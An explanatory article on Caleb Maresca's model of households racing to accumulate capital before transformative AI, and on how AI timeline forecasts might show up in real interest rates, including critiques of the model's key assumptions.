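# Caleb Maresca's model of wealth racing and interest rates before transformative AI

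## Why expecting transformative AI could change interest rates today

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that households who expect AI to take over human work will race to build up savings years before it does, and that this race would push one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Saving and interest rates rise together in this model, even though more saving normally makes borrowing cheaper by increasing the money available to lend.

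Maresca, a PhD student in economics at New York University who also does technical AI research, released the paper in February 2025. By transformative AI (TAI) he means AI that permanently speeds up productivity growth and also replaces human labor. His own contribution concerns the replacement of labor, but the model makes little sense without an older idea about growth and interest rates.

### Why people who expect to be rich want to borrow

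The interest rate here is the real rate, which is the return on a safe bond after inflation. If a bond pays 5% in a year when prices rise by 3%, its owner can buy about 2% more at the end of the year than at the start. Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with the price level, so the published yields on these bonds are roughly real interest rates.

The usual explanation for why a technology that may arrive in twenty years would affect interest rates today is consumption smoothing. An extra $100 is worth more to a person in a year when they are poor than in a year when they are rich, so people like to move spending from their rich years to their poor ones. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years would like to borrow now, or at least to stop saving. But a whole economy can't do this at once, because every borrower needs a lender, so the interest rate has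 to rise until people are content to wait.

The Euler equation for bonds pins down the rate at which they are content. Take a household that gives up one unit of consumption this year, puts it in a bond and spends the proceeds next year. If the swap made the household better off, it would buy more bonds, and if the swap made it worse off, it would borrow instead. At the household's best plan, a small swap does neither:

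u′(consumption now) = β × (1 + r) × E[u′(consumption next year)]

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, which falls as consumption rises. The discount factor β is a little below 1 and reflects impatience, r is the real interest rate, and E is the average over possible futures. The left side is what the household gives up, and the right side is what it gets back.

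Economists usually give u a form in which a single number, risk aversion, sets how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. Add a chance that everybody dies before the bond pays out, and the equation boils down to an approximation that is easy to remember:

r ≈ impatience + (risk aversion × expected consumption growth) + annual chance of extinction

Maresca uses log utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, and a discount factor of 0.99. With no uncertainty and no extinction risk, one plus the interest rate equals one plus the growth rate, divided by 0.99. At 1.8% a year, his figure for current growth, the interest rate is about 2.8% (1.018/0.99 ≈ 1.028). At 30%, his figure for growth after TAI, it is about 31% (1.30/0.99 ≈ 1.313). Maresca gives the rate after TAI as approximately 35%, but his formula and parameters produce 31%. Adding a 1% annual chance of extinction to ordinary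 growth would raise the rate from 2.8% to about 3.9%.

If everybody knew that growth would stay at 1.8% for twenty years and then jump to 30%, today's one-year rate would not move, because growth over the next year would be unchanged. But a 30-year bond would span ten years of the boom, and the same arithmetic puts its rate at about 11.6% a year. The argument about AI and interest rates is therefore mostly about long-term rates, and the jump in the one-year rate that Maresca finds needs further explanation.

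Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates. If growth next year has a one-in-ten chance of being 30% and is otherwise 1.8%, average growth is 4.6%. If growth were certain to be 4.6%, the interest rate would be 5.7%, but with this uncertainty the Euler equation gives 5.1%. The household puts extra weight on the outcome without a boom, because it would need the money more then. So news that raises expected growth can in principle lower interest rates, if it makes the future uncertain enough.

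### Reading AI forecasts off the bond market

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, of Stanford, MIT and Oxford, used this logic to infer from financial markets what investors expect from AI. If advanced AI is "aligned", meaning it does what people want, growth explodes, which they define as reaching 30% a year. If it isn't, and it kills everyone, nobody will be around to spend their savings. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, so either expectation should push up long-term real rates. This makes it possible to interpret rates without first settling whether AI will go well.

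Long-term real interest rates in 2021 and 2022 gave little sign that markets expected TAI soon. In the autumn of 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in any of the data that Chow and colleagues examined. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher, put the median arrival date of TAI at 2040 in 2022. When Chow and colleagues used a set of her forecasts in a standard growth model, they got rates well above market rates.

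Chow and colleagues conclude from this that either investors, who have money at stake, are right and TAI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong and real rates are too low. In the second case, anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimate this unclaimed profit to be on the order of $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. They treat market efficiency as a reasonable starting point and conclude that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years, but they call their argument only one model among several that a forecaster should consult.

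Stock prices are harder to interpret than interest rates as evidence of beliefs about AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, so hope and fear about AI have opposite effects on their prices. The company that builds TAI may not be listed, or a government may seize it. Faster growth would also raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so its net effect on share prices is unclear even if all goes well.

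Real rates have since risen somewhat. Haver Analytics, using Federal Reserve Board estimates, puts the average neutral real rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy) at roughly 1.2% across eleven advanced economies, the highest since before the financial crisis. That is still far below what explosive growth would imply. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

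### Do real rates actually follow growth?

Low interest rates suggest that TAI is distant only if rates rise when people expect growth. Several earlier studies had found that link to be weak or even negative. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the paper that grew out of the post, attribute much of this to how real rates were measured. Most bonds promise a fixed sum of money, so researchers calculate the real rate by subtracting expected inflation, which they usually extrapolate from past inflation. In September 2023, this method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is large when real rates are only one or two percent.

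So they measured real rates differently. For fourteen countries they took 10-year yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a larger sample they took ordinary 10-year yields and subtracted the inflation that professionals forecast in surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, which cover 89 countries. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against a government failing to pay. Then they regressed the real rate on the growth that the same forecasters expected over the next ten years, first comparing levels and then comparing changes over time. The coefficients give the rise in the real rate, in percentage points, that goes with one extra point of expected growth:

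| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

(Each range covers two regressions, one on expected consumption growth and one on expected GDP growth; for levels of ordinary bonds the two agree.)

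Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates from changes more than those from levels, because taking changes removes any constant error in measuring a country's real rate. The average coefficient across the changes is 0.53, about half the value of 1 that the simple theory predicts under log utility, since the coefficient in that theory equals risk aversion. If we take that estimate at face value, a jump in expected growth from 1.8% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to long-term rates instead of 28, which is still far outside the historical record.

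This extrapolation is hard to take at face value, though. The main regressions leave out every case in which forecasters changed their growth expectations by more than half a point between surveys (including those cases doesn't change the signs), so the extrapolation goes from revisions of half a point or less to a jump of 28 points. Expected growth also explains little of the variation in real rates. It accounts for 21% to 27% of the variation in the levels of inflation-linked yields, and 10% or less in every regression on changes. Chow and colleagues reply that a shock as big as TAI would outweigh all the other influences on rates. That seems plausible, but no country in the sample has experienced a shock nearly large enough to test it.

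Growth and interest rates could also move together without one causing the other. An aging population, for instance, might slow growth and lower rates at the same time. The 2023 paper announces a test that would get around this problem by using new patents as a source of surprise changes in growth expectations, but the section for it contains only a summary sentence and the words "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, still says that growth expectations cause higher rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) summarize the June 2026 version more cautiously. They write that Chow and colleagues find a correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and realized growth, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at shorter-term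 rates or used other stand-ins for expected inflation. Every version keeps the core argument that growth and extinction risk both raise rates, while uncertainty about future consumption can lower them by making people save as a precaution.

There is even less evidence for the extinction half of the argument, because nobody has a record of how extinction risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues' best evidence is about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So people do invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but Chow and colleagues found no study that tests whether a shared fear of extinction would affect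 bond yields.

### Who gets the wages?

The simplest version of this theory treats the economy as a single household that earns all the wages and owns all the capital. If machines take over the work, the household's income just shifts from wages to returns on capital. Real workers can lose their wages to AI that someone else owns, without receiving those returns.

Chow and colleagues considered inequality in the 2023 post. If only a small elite expects to become extremely rich, everyone else may go on saving as before, and rates would rise by less. They gave two reasons to doubt that this matters much. Investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the elite's wish to spend early would still dominate the bond market. And growth of 30% across a whole economy could hardly happen without benefiting nearly everyone. I think most economists would find the second reason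 weaker, since total output can grow enormously while former wage earners receive very little of it.

In both replies, households have no influence over how the gains are divided. Maresca asks what households would do if they could influence it. The income at stake is large, because wages make up 64% of output in his calibration, and after TAI all of that income goes to whoever controls the AI systems doing the work. If a household's share depends on how much capital it owns when TAI arrives, it has a reason to save now that is separate from smoothing consumption.

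The model's parameter λ sets how strongly wealth determines those shares. When λ = 0, wealth makes no difference, as if every household received one AI worker that earned exactly what the household used to earn. TAI then brings faster growth, and nobody gains or loses from the automation itself. This case reproduces the growth argument of Chow and colleagues, without the extinction risk, and Maresca uses it as the benchmark for measuring what the race for AI labor adds.

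## How the race for AI labor raises the interest rate

When λ is above 0, a household does better after TAI if it owned more capital than other households when TAI arrived. Maresca adds this incentive to the neoclassical growth model, the standard textbook account of saving and investment, and changes little else.

### Households, firms and the arrival of TAI

The economy has a very large number of identical households. They start with the same capital, do the same amount of work and hold the same beliefs about AI. Each year a household receives its wages, the return on its capital and the interest on any bonds it owns. It can consume this money or invest it in capital or bonds. It can also borrow, which means holding a negative amount of bonds.

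Bonds in the model are loans between households, so they add up to zero across the economy. Because the households are identical and make the same choices, each must hold zero bonds. The interest rate is therefore the rate at which no household wants to lend or borrow.

Firms produce output Y from capital K and labor L with a Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

A is productivity, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Maresca sets α at 0.36, which leaves 64% for wages. Capital wears out at a rate δ of 2.5% a year. What one more unit of capital earns after this depreciation is the capital rental rate:

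r_k = α × (A × L / K)^(1−α) − δ

The more capital there is per unit of labor, the less an additional unit of capital earns. If nobody expects TAI, the rental rate and the interest rate both settle at about 2.8%, because households would otherwise all move into whichever asset paid more. With Maresca's parameters, the capital stock is then worth almost seven years of output, and households consume about 71% of output.

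Maresca uses a discount factor of 0.99 and a depreciation rate of 2.5%, which he describes as standard. These values are standard for quarterly models, but his periods are years, and economists more often choose a discount factor around 0.96 for annual models. His households are therefore unusually patient, which matters a lot for the value of winning AI labor.

In Maresca's model, TAI arrives in a year that nobody can predict or influence. When it does, AI takes over all human work and growth jumps to 30%, a rate Maresca takes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy.

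The total amount of labor in the model is fixed. AI systems replace workers one for one, so all of the extra growth comes from productivity. Maresca does this to keep the division of wages separate from growth, but it also means that saving can't create more AI labor. A household can only get more of it by taking it from other households. Real companies do expand their AI systems by buying chips and building data centers. Maresca considers treating AI labor as a second kind of capital that grows with investment, but leaves this for later work because it would complicate the model considerably. He also acknowledges that spending on research probably affects when TAI arrives, although it can't in the model.

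### Dividing up the AI labor

Before TAI, every household supplies one unit of labor. When TAI arrives, household i receives this many units of AI labor:

AI labor of household i = (k_i / K)^λ ÷ average of (k / K)^λ over all households

Here k_i is the household's own capital and K is the average. The division at the end only makes the shares add up to the fixed total. The table shows the rule in two cases. In the first, a single household has 10% more capital than everyone else. In the second, half the households own 1.5 times the average and half own 0.5 times the average.

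| λ | One household with 10% more capital | Richer half | Poorer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

As λ grows without limit, the share of AI labor going to the richest households approaches 100%. Maresca's baseline is λ = 1, where each household's AI labor is proportional to its capital, and he also computes results for 2 and 4. He thinks the true value could be well above 1, because control over AI may concentrate among the very wealthiest. He doesn't model how wealth turns into control, but mentions that it could happen through markets or politics.

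The division of AI labor happens once and is permanent. A household that becomes rich a year after TAI gets no additional AI labor, so households have to race for wealth beforehand.

Maresca describes the rule as depending on wealth, but the formula contains only capital. A household with all its money in bonds would get no AI labor when λ is above 0. A household that had borrowed all the money for its capital would get as much as a debt-free household with the same capital. The model's high interest rates depend on the formula counting only capital.

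### When households expect TAI

Maresca assumes that TAI requires some number of technical breakthroughs and that each month brings a small chance of one. If it took three breakthroughs and the monthly chance were 2%, TAI would take 150 months on average, or twelve and a half years. It would be unlikely in the first year, because all three breakthroughs would have to come in quick succession. Maresca treats both numbers as uncertain and uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, for the monthly chance. He then adds up the monthly probabilities into yearly ones and cuts the distribution off after 60 years. He assigns the remaining probability to TAI never coming, which includes the case where someone invents very capable AI but the economy doesn't change much.

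Households don't see the breakthroughs happen and learn only that TAI hasn't arrived yet. Each year that passes without it, they shift the probability they had given to that year onto the remaining possibilities.

Maresca fits this distribution to two sets of forecasts. One comes from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 median was 2040. The other comes from *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion in which participants estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's median was 13 years, Daniel Kokotajlo's was 4 and Ege Erdil's was 40, so Maresca's choice of forecaster matters. Cotra now expects faster progress. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that within a couple of years AI systems would be able to keep AI research going without humans, if only barely. She expects that about three years later, removing the humans would speed up the research.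 If the model were fitted to her current views, TAI would probably arrive much sooner in it.

The other forecasts come from the website Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with better reputations. On the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), the median forecast from about 1,500 people was April 2030 around the time of Maresca's paper. They gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by October 2026 and the same chance of arrival after April 2038. The median was January 2032 in a slightly earlier snapshot and November 2030 in a snapshot from 2026, when forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by March 2028.

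Another problem is that the Metaculus forecasters are predicting when someone will announce a general AI system, while Maresca needs the year when growth jumps to 30% and all human work disappears. On a separate Metaculus question with only 35 forecasters, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after such a system is about 7.4%. Many of the people whose dates Maresca borrows apparently don't expect anything like his version of TAI.

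Most households today probably don't hold either set of beliefs, as Maresca points out. The model describes what would happen if everyone did.

### Why bonds have to pay more than capital

The Euler equation for bonds is the same as before, with r_b for the interest rate. The average E now covers the case where TAI arrives next year, which has probability p, and the case where it doesn't. Neither λ nor AI labor appears in this equation, so the race can only affect the interest rate by changing how much households consume now and expect to consume next year.

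Capital is different, because one more unit of it has two benefits. It earns the rental rate, and if TAI arrives next year, it wins the household some extra AI labor. For a household with average capital, 1% more capital brings about λ% more AI labor, so one more unit of capital brings λ/k units of AI labor. Each of those units earns wages in every year from then on. Write V for the value of all these wages, with each year's wage multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption in that year and discounted back to today:

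V = β × w₁ × u′(c₁) + β² × w₂ × u′(c₂) + β³ × w₃ × u′(c₃) + …

The wages w and the consumption c are those of a world in which TAI arrives next year. The Euler equation for capital is then

u′(consumption now) = β × E[(1 + r_k) × u′(consumption next year)] + p × (λ/k) × V

The last term is the strategic premium. Without it, this would be the bond equation with r_k in place of r_b. The left sides of the two Euler equations are the same, so the right sides must be equal too. If we take next year's rental rate as known, subtracting one equation from the other gives the wedge:

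r_b − r_k = p × (λ/k) × V ÷ (β × E[u′(consumption next year)])

(Maresca's printed version leaves out the β on the right, which changes the answer by about 1%.)

The interest rate has to be higher than the return on capital. If both were 2.8%, a household could borrow $10,000 and buy capital with it, and the return would exactly cover the interest. The household would then get extra AI labor for free if TAI arrived. Every household would want to borrow as much as possible, and none would want to lend, because a household that lends $10,000 has $10,000 less capital when the AI labor is divided up. The interest rate therefore has to rise until the extra interest on a loan equals the value of the chance to get more AI labor.

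Buying capital with borrowed money wins a household more AI labor because the allocation rule ignores debts. If the rule used net wealth instead, adding bonds and subtracting debts, this borrowing would win no extra AI labor. The strategic premium would then appear in both Euler equations, and the wedge would vanish.

Since all households are identical, they all save more by the same amount. Each still has the average amount of capital when TAI arrives and so gets one unit of AI labor, just as it would have if nobody had raced. But no household wants to stop racing on its own, because at λ = 1, a household that let its capital fall to half the average would lose half of its AI labor forever.

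Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant's best choice leaves all of them worse off. If households could agree to save only what growth expectations alone justify, they would all consume more now and end up with the same shares. The extra capital does produce more output later, but apart from the race, that output is worth less to households than the consumption they give up for it. This conclusion assumes that saving has no effect on AI itself. If saving paid for data centers that brought TAI forward, some of the extra saving could benefit everyone.

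The wedge between the interest rate and the rental rate lasts only until TAI arrives and the shares are settled. For a 30-year bond, Maresca applies the same reasoning but adds up the strategic premium over every year in which TAI might arrive before the bond matures.

Maresca solves the model by following a separate path for each year transformative AI could arrive, plus one on which it never does. On each path, he starts from a distant year when the economy has settled down and works backward to find what households do in every earlier year.

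### How large is the wedge?

Maresca computes his results numerically, but a rough formula makes them easier to understand. The formula and arithmetic below approximate his model and don't come from his paper.

With log utility, marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, so each term in V depends only on the ratio of wages to consumption. Once growth has settled at 30% a year, wages are 64% of output and consumption is about 65%, so the ratio is about 0.98. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding up all future years multiplies this by 99, and dividing by β turns the 99 into 100. If the economy gets to its new growth path quickly after TAI, the wedge is approximately

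r_b − r_k ≈ 98 × p × λ × (consumption / capital)

where consumption and capital are next year's.

The 30% growth rate has almost no effect on the 98. Wages grow enormously after TAI, but so does consumption, and with log utility an extra dollar loses value exactly as fast as consumption grows. If growth rose only to the 7.4% that the Metaculus forecasters expect, the 98 would become about 95. This cancellation is specific to log utility. If risk aversion were higher, wages earned during the boom would be worth less, and the premium would shrink. Patience matters far more than growth. With a discount factor of 0.96, the 98 would fall to about 23.

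Suppose the chance of TAI arriving next year is 2% and λ = 1. Before anyone expects TAI, annual consumption is about 0.105 times the capital stock. If households kept consuming at that rate, the wedge would be 98 × 0.02 × 0.105, or about 21 percentage points.

The effect is this large because AI labor is so valuable. For a household with average capital, buying 1% more capital costs about 9.5% of a year's consumption. If TAI arrives next year, the extra capital gives the household 1% more AI labor forever, which is worth about 98% of a year's consumption, or ten times what the capital cost. Even a 2% chance that TAI arrives next year therefore adds about 21 percentage points to the expected annual return on capital.

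But this can't be the equilibrium. Adding the rental rate of 2.8% would put the interest rate above 23%, and by the bond equation, households would accept that rate only if they expected their consumption to grow by about 22% over the next year. Consumption can't grow that fast from its normal level in an economy with productivity growth of 1.8%. Households would want to save far more, so they cut consumption.

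Cutting consumption shrinks the wedge. The less a household consumes, the more painful it is to give up another unit, while the AI wages it might win are worth as much as before. Suppose households cut consumption from 71% of output to 20%. The ratio of consumption to capital falls to about 0.03, and the wedge falls to about 6 percentage points. The interest rate is then between 8% and 9%, which requires consumption to grow by about 7% over the next year. This is feasible because an economy that invests 80% of its output expands its capital stock by about 9% in the first year. The new capital lowers the rental rate from 2.8% to about 2.6%, a decline much smaller than the wedge.

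The high one-year interest rate comes from a collapse in consumption. The prospect of growth from TAI barely affects the one-year rate on its own. The race raises it by leading households to cut consumption so much today that they expect to consume noticeably more next year even if TAI doesn't come.

The same arithmetic explains why raising λ further has little effect. If consumption stayed the same, going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 would double the wedge from 6 points to 12. But if households respond by halving their consumption again, both this year and next, the wedge returns to 6. Their consumption still grows at the same rate, so the bond equation gives the same interest rate. The savings rate, however, rises from 80% to 90% of output, so capital grows a little faster, and consumption can too. Each further halving of consumption adds less to savings, because households can't save more than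 the economy produces, so each further increase in λ has less effect on growth and on the interest rate.

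## What the model predicts and which assumptions produce it

Maresca's computed results flatten in the same way as λ rises. The table gives his interest rates for the first year in which all households hold one of the two forecasts. If households did not expect TAI, every rate in the table would be about 2.8%.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
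|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 6.8 percentage points to the one-year rate under Cotra's forecast and 13.3 points under the Metaculus forecast. Doubling λ to 2 adds only another 0.65 and 1.36 points, and doubling it again adds 0.37 and 0.81. (Maresca describes the Metaculus increases more loosely in his text, as over 11 points from 0 to 1 and about 0.7 from 2 to 4.) So once λ reaches 1, making wealth tilt the division of AI labor more strongly has little further effect on interest rates.

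With no race, the Metaculus forecast produces a lower 30-year rate than Cotra's, even though it puts TAI nearer. This is probably because a 30-year bond is worth most to its owner if TAI still hasn't arrived when the bond matures, since the owner is then relatively poor. The rate therefore depends heavily on the chance of a very long wait, and the Metaculus forecast has a long tail of late dates as well as a good chance of early arrival.

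The race then adds 5.0 percentage points to the 30-year rate under Cotra's forecast and 6.8 under the Metaculus one. Under Cotra's forecast, $1,000 invested for thirty years grows to about $8,100 at the 7.21% rate without the race and about $31,800 at the 12.22% rate with it.

Maresca also calculates rates for later years, assuming TAI still hasn't arrived. Under the Metaculus forecast, the one-year rate spikes during the first five years and then declines. Under Cotra's forecast, it rises gradually and later falls a little. If TAI does arrive, the rate soon settles at its new long-run level of about 31%.

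### Saving 80% of output

Households initially save around 80% of output, compared with about 29% before anyone expects TAI. They keep this up for a long time under Cotra's forecast, while the savings rate drops sooner under the Metaculus forecast. Without the race, the same forecasts make households save less because they expect to be rich. For the first 5 to 12 years, they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital.

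This saving makes capital less scarce, so the capital rental rate gradually falls. With Maresca's parameters, ten years of saving 80% would roughly double the capital stock and cut the rental rate from 2.8% to about 1.3%.

Maresca calls the predicted savings rates "admittedly extreme" and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. He suggests that borrowing limits, gradual automation or differences in belief could make the savings rates more plausible while still letting savings and interest rates rise together.

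But a more plausible savings rate wouldn't necessarily mean a lower interest rate. The effect depends on what holds saving back. Suppose rent and other commitments stop households from cutting their spending, but they can still borrow to buy capital. The wedge is larger when consumption is higher, so it would stay closer to the 21 points of the earlier example than to the 6 points that remained after households cut back. Limits on borrowing would instead reduce the wedge, because it is needed only to discourage people from borrowing to buy capital.

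### If bonds counted too

The assumption that does the most work is that only capital wins AI labor, because the wedge vanishes if the division goes by net wealth instead. The derivation isn't in Maresca's paper, but it uses only his equations. The Euler equation for bonds gains the strategic premium:

u′(consumption now) = β × (1 + r_b) × E[u′(consumption next year)] + p × (λ/k) × V

The equation for capital ends in the same term, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it. If next year's rental rate is known, this leaves r_b = r_k.

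The equation for capital hasn't changed and households still hold no bonds on net, so they race, save and consume exactly as much as in Maresca's version and build up the same capital. Only the interest rate differs. With this one change, the race for AI labor makes interest rates fall. The rate would be about 2.6% in the first year, compared with Maresca's 9.85% or 16.34%, and would then follow the rental rate down.

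The wedge shrinks in proportion to the extent that bonds count as capital. If a dollar in bonds counted as half a dollar of capital, the first-year rate would be roughly 6% under Cotra's forecast and 9.5% under the Metaculus one.

Maresca states the assumption but doesn't argue for it. One could argue that owning data centers or shares in AI companies gives people a claim on AI labor that a government bond doesn't, and that bondholders may be unable to switch at a fair price once TAI has arrived. That seems reasonable if TAI comes as a surprise, but if people can see it coming, bondholders can sell a month before it arrives and buy what they need. The channels Maresca mentions, markets and politics, also fit net wealth better. A billionaire with a portfolio of Treasury bonds can presumably lobby as well as one who owns factories, and neither gains much influence by going deeper into debt.

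### A price at which nobody borrows

Since the model's identical households never lend to one another, nobody actually pays the 10–16%.

In a real bond market, borrowers and lenders often disagree about the future. Someone who doesn't expect TAI and owns capital earning 2.8% would sell it and lend out the proceeds at 10%. People who do expect TAI would borrow the money to buy the capital. With enough skeptics willing to lend, the interest rate would probably settle above the rental rate but well below Maresca's figures. He lists differences in wealth and in beliefs as extensions for later work, and his 2026 model drops the assumption of identical households.

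The predicted interest rate also depends on households being able to borrow. If nobody could borrow, the model would no longer determine the rate, because at any rate below Maresca's, every household would want a loan but none could get one, and the market would still clear with no lending. Banks do lend against capital, but seldom without limit, and a household with little collateral can't borrow to join the race at any interest rate.

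### A fixed supply of AI labor

In the model, a household can buy a little extra capital and, if TAI arrives the next year, receive AI labor worth about ten times as much. This return is possible only because the supply of AI labor is fixed. If companies could produce more AI workers by buying chips and electricity, competition would push the price of AI labor down toward its production cost, and the initial shares would be worth much less.

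The size of the reduction depends on how long the shortage lasts. Households in Maresca's model keep their shares forever, so the approximation in the previous section multiplies the chance of TAI by 98. If the shortage lasted ten years and anyone could then build AI labor at cost, that multiplier would be about 9. With a 2% chance of TAI next year and consumption at its normal level, the wedge would be about 2 percentage points instead of 21.

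Shortages could last longer than that because chip factories and power plants take years to build, and the first owners of AI labor might use their political influence to keep others out. Maresca's model assumes the extreme case, in which they succeed permanently and the race has the highest possible stakes.

### Does saving bring TAI closer?

When Maresca presented the paper online, a reader objected to his description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The reader argued that household savings would pay for the data centers that make TAI arrive sooner, so the saving wouldn't be collectively self-defeating.

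Maresca called this a reasonable criticism and agreed that his model misses the link from investment to arrival dates, which he thought would be hard to model realistically. He said the strategic motive matters too, and quoted Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who expected companies to overbuild because "everybody's going to race." He thought both mechanisms were probably at work. He added that the extra capital would eventually raise consumption even if TAI never came, and that he didn't mean to make strong claims about social welfare.

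That last point is a retreat from the paper, where the prisoner's dilemma is itself a claim about welfare.

The objection weakens the interest rate prediction much less. No single household can noticeably change the date of TAI, so each still has the same reason to race. If households' combined saving makes TAI more likely next year, the strategic premium rises, because it is proportional to that probability. Investment in AI could therefore intensify the race while making it less wasteful.

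### When everyone believes the specialists

Every household in the model adopts a specialist's forecast in the same year, and consumption collapses at once. The median date on Metaculus is now April 15, 2030, only eleven days later than it was around the time of the paper, but it is now a little over three years away instead of five.

The Metaculus median moved in between, and had slipped to 2033 by February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. The review also criticizes the question's definition of general AI because it includes robotic skills, which are behind other abilities, but doesn't require long independent projects or original scientific insight.

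The Metaculus forecasters had given a one-in-four chance that transformative AI would arrive by October 2026. Once that month had passed without it, Maresca's updating rule would have moved the median to somewhere between 2030 and 2038. The date hasn't moved, so the forecasters must have seen enough progress to cancel the delay.

Other forecasters have shortened their timelines further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Cotra, whose forecast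 Maresca used, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January 2026 software predictions already felt "much too conservative."

Nearer TAI dates raise the interest rate in two ways. First, they raise the strategic premium, which grows with the chance of TAI in the coming year. Second, lenders want compensation for the chance that TAI arrives, much as they would for a risk of extinction. TAI ends the race, so households that were consuming 20% of output can go back to 70% or more. Their consumption at least triples, which makes a bond that pays out that year worth much less to them.

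If there is a 50% chance that TAI arrives next year, the effect on lenders alone raises the one-year rate above 50%, even if households expect no increase in consumption without TAI. This figure is calculated from the bond equation with Maresca's discount factor; he doesn't consider probabilities this high. Automating all white-collar work is a smaller change than his TAI, which also automates physical work and brings 30% growth, so the two probabilities aren't interchangeable. Still, if most investors held the views of Lifland and colleagues and behaved like Maresca's households, the effect on bond yields would be visible without a regression.

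Most people don't hold such views. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 for the public. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Beliefs could therefore shift quickly, but the model can't predict whether or when they will. It also doesn't cover the years when some people have changed their minds and others haven't, which may matter most to anyone trying to profit from the shift.

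### Advice drawn from the model

Arden Berg, who worked with Maresca on a summary of the paper for people interested in effective charity, thinks that AI safety charities should hedge against high interest rates. He argues that if TAI is close, the danger is greatest and safety research most needs money. A bet that pays off when rates rise would give charities more money if TAI is near and less if it is far away. He doesn't recommend any particular investment.

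Moving money toward the most dangerous futures makes sense whatever the mechanism, but betting on interest rates may be a poor way to do it. If bonds count toward AI labor, the race lowers short-term rates, and a charity that bet on a rise could lose money just when it needed funds. The bet could also pay off too late if investors change their minds only shortly before TAI arrives.

Berg also suggests a basic income tied to the use of AI, which would lower λ. It would support people who can't find work after TAI and weaken the race beforehand, because households would gain less by saving more than others. In Maresca's model, dividing half of the AI labor equally and the rest according to capital has the same effect on identical households as halving λ. Judging by the pattern in his results, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 might reduce the one-year rate by only one or two percentage points. To prevent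 most of the rise, a government would have to promise to share nearly all of the AI labor equally, and households would have to believe the promise years in advance.

Berg thinks it may be reasonable for individuals to consume less and invest more before short timelines become widely accepted, unless they expect AI to end in disaster or to bring almost instant abundance. This would mean entering the wealth race early, which helps a household only if others don't do the same. In *AI Hype Will Plunge America Into Financial Ruin, Economist Warns*, the journalist Wilkins quotes Maresca as saying that the best thing people can do together is press politicians to share the wealth from TAI broadly. Individually, he says, they should prepare for their skills to lose much of their value, which for most people would mean losing their largest source of income.

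## Theory and evidence that interest rates could fall instead

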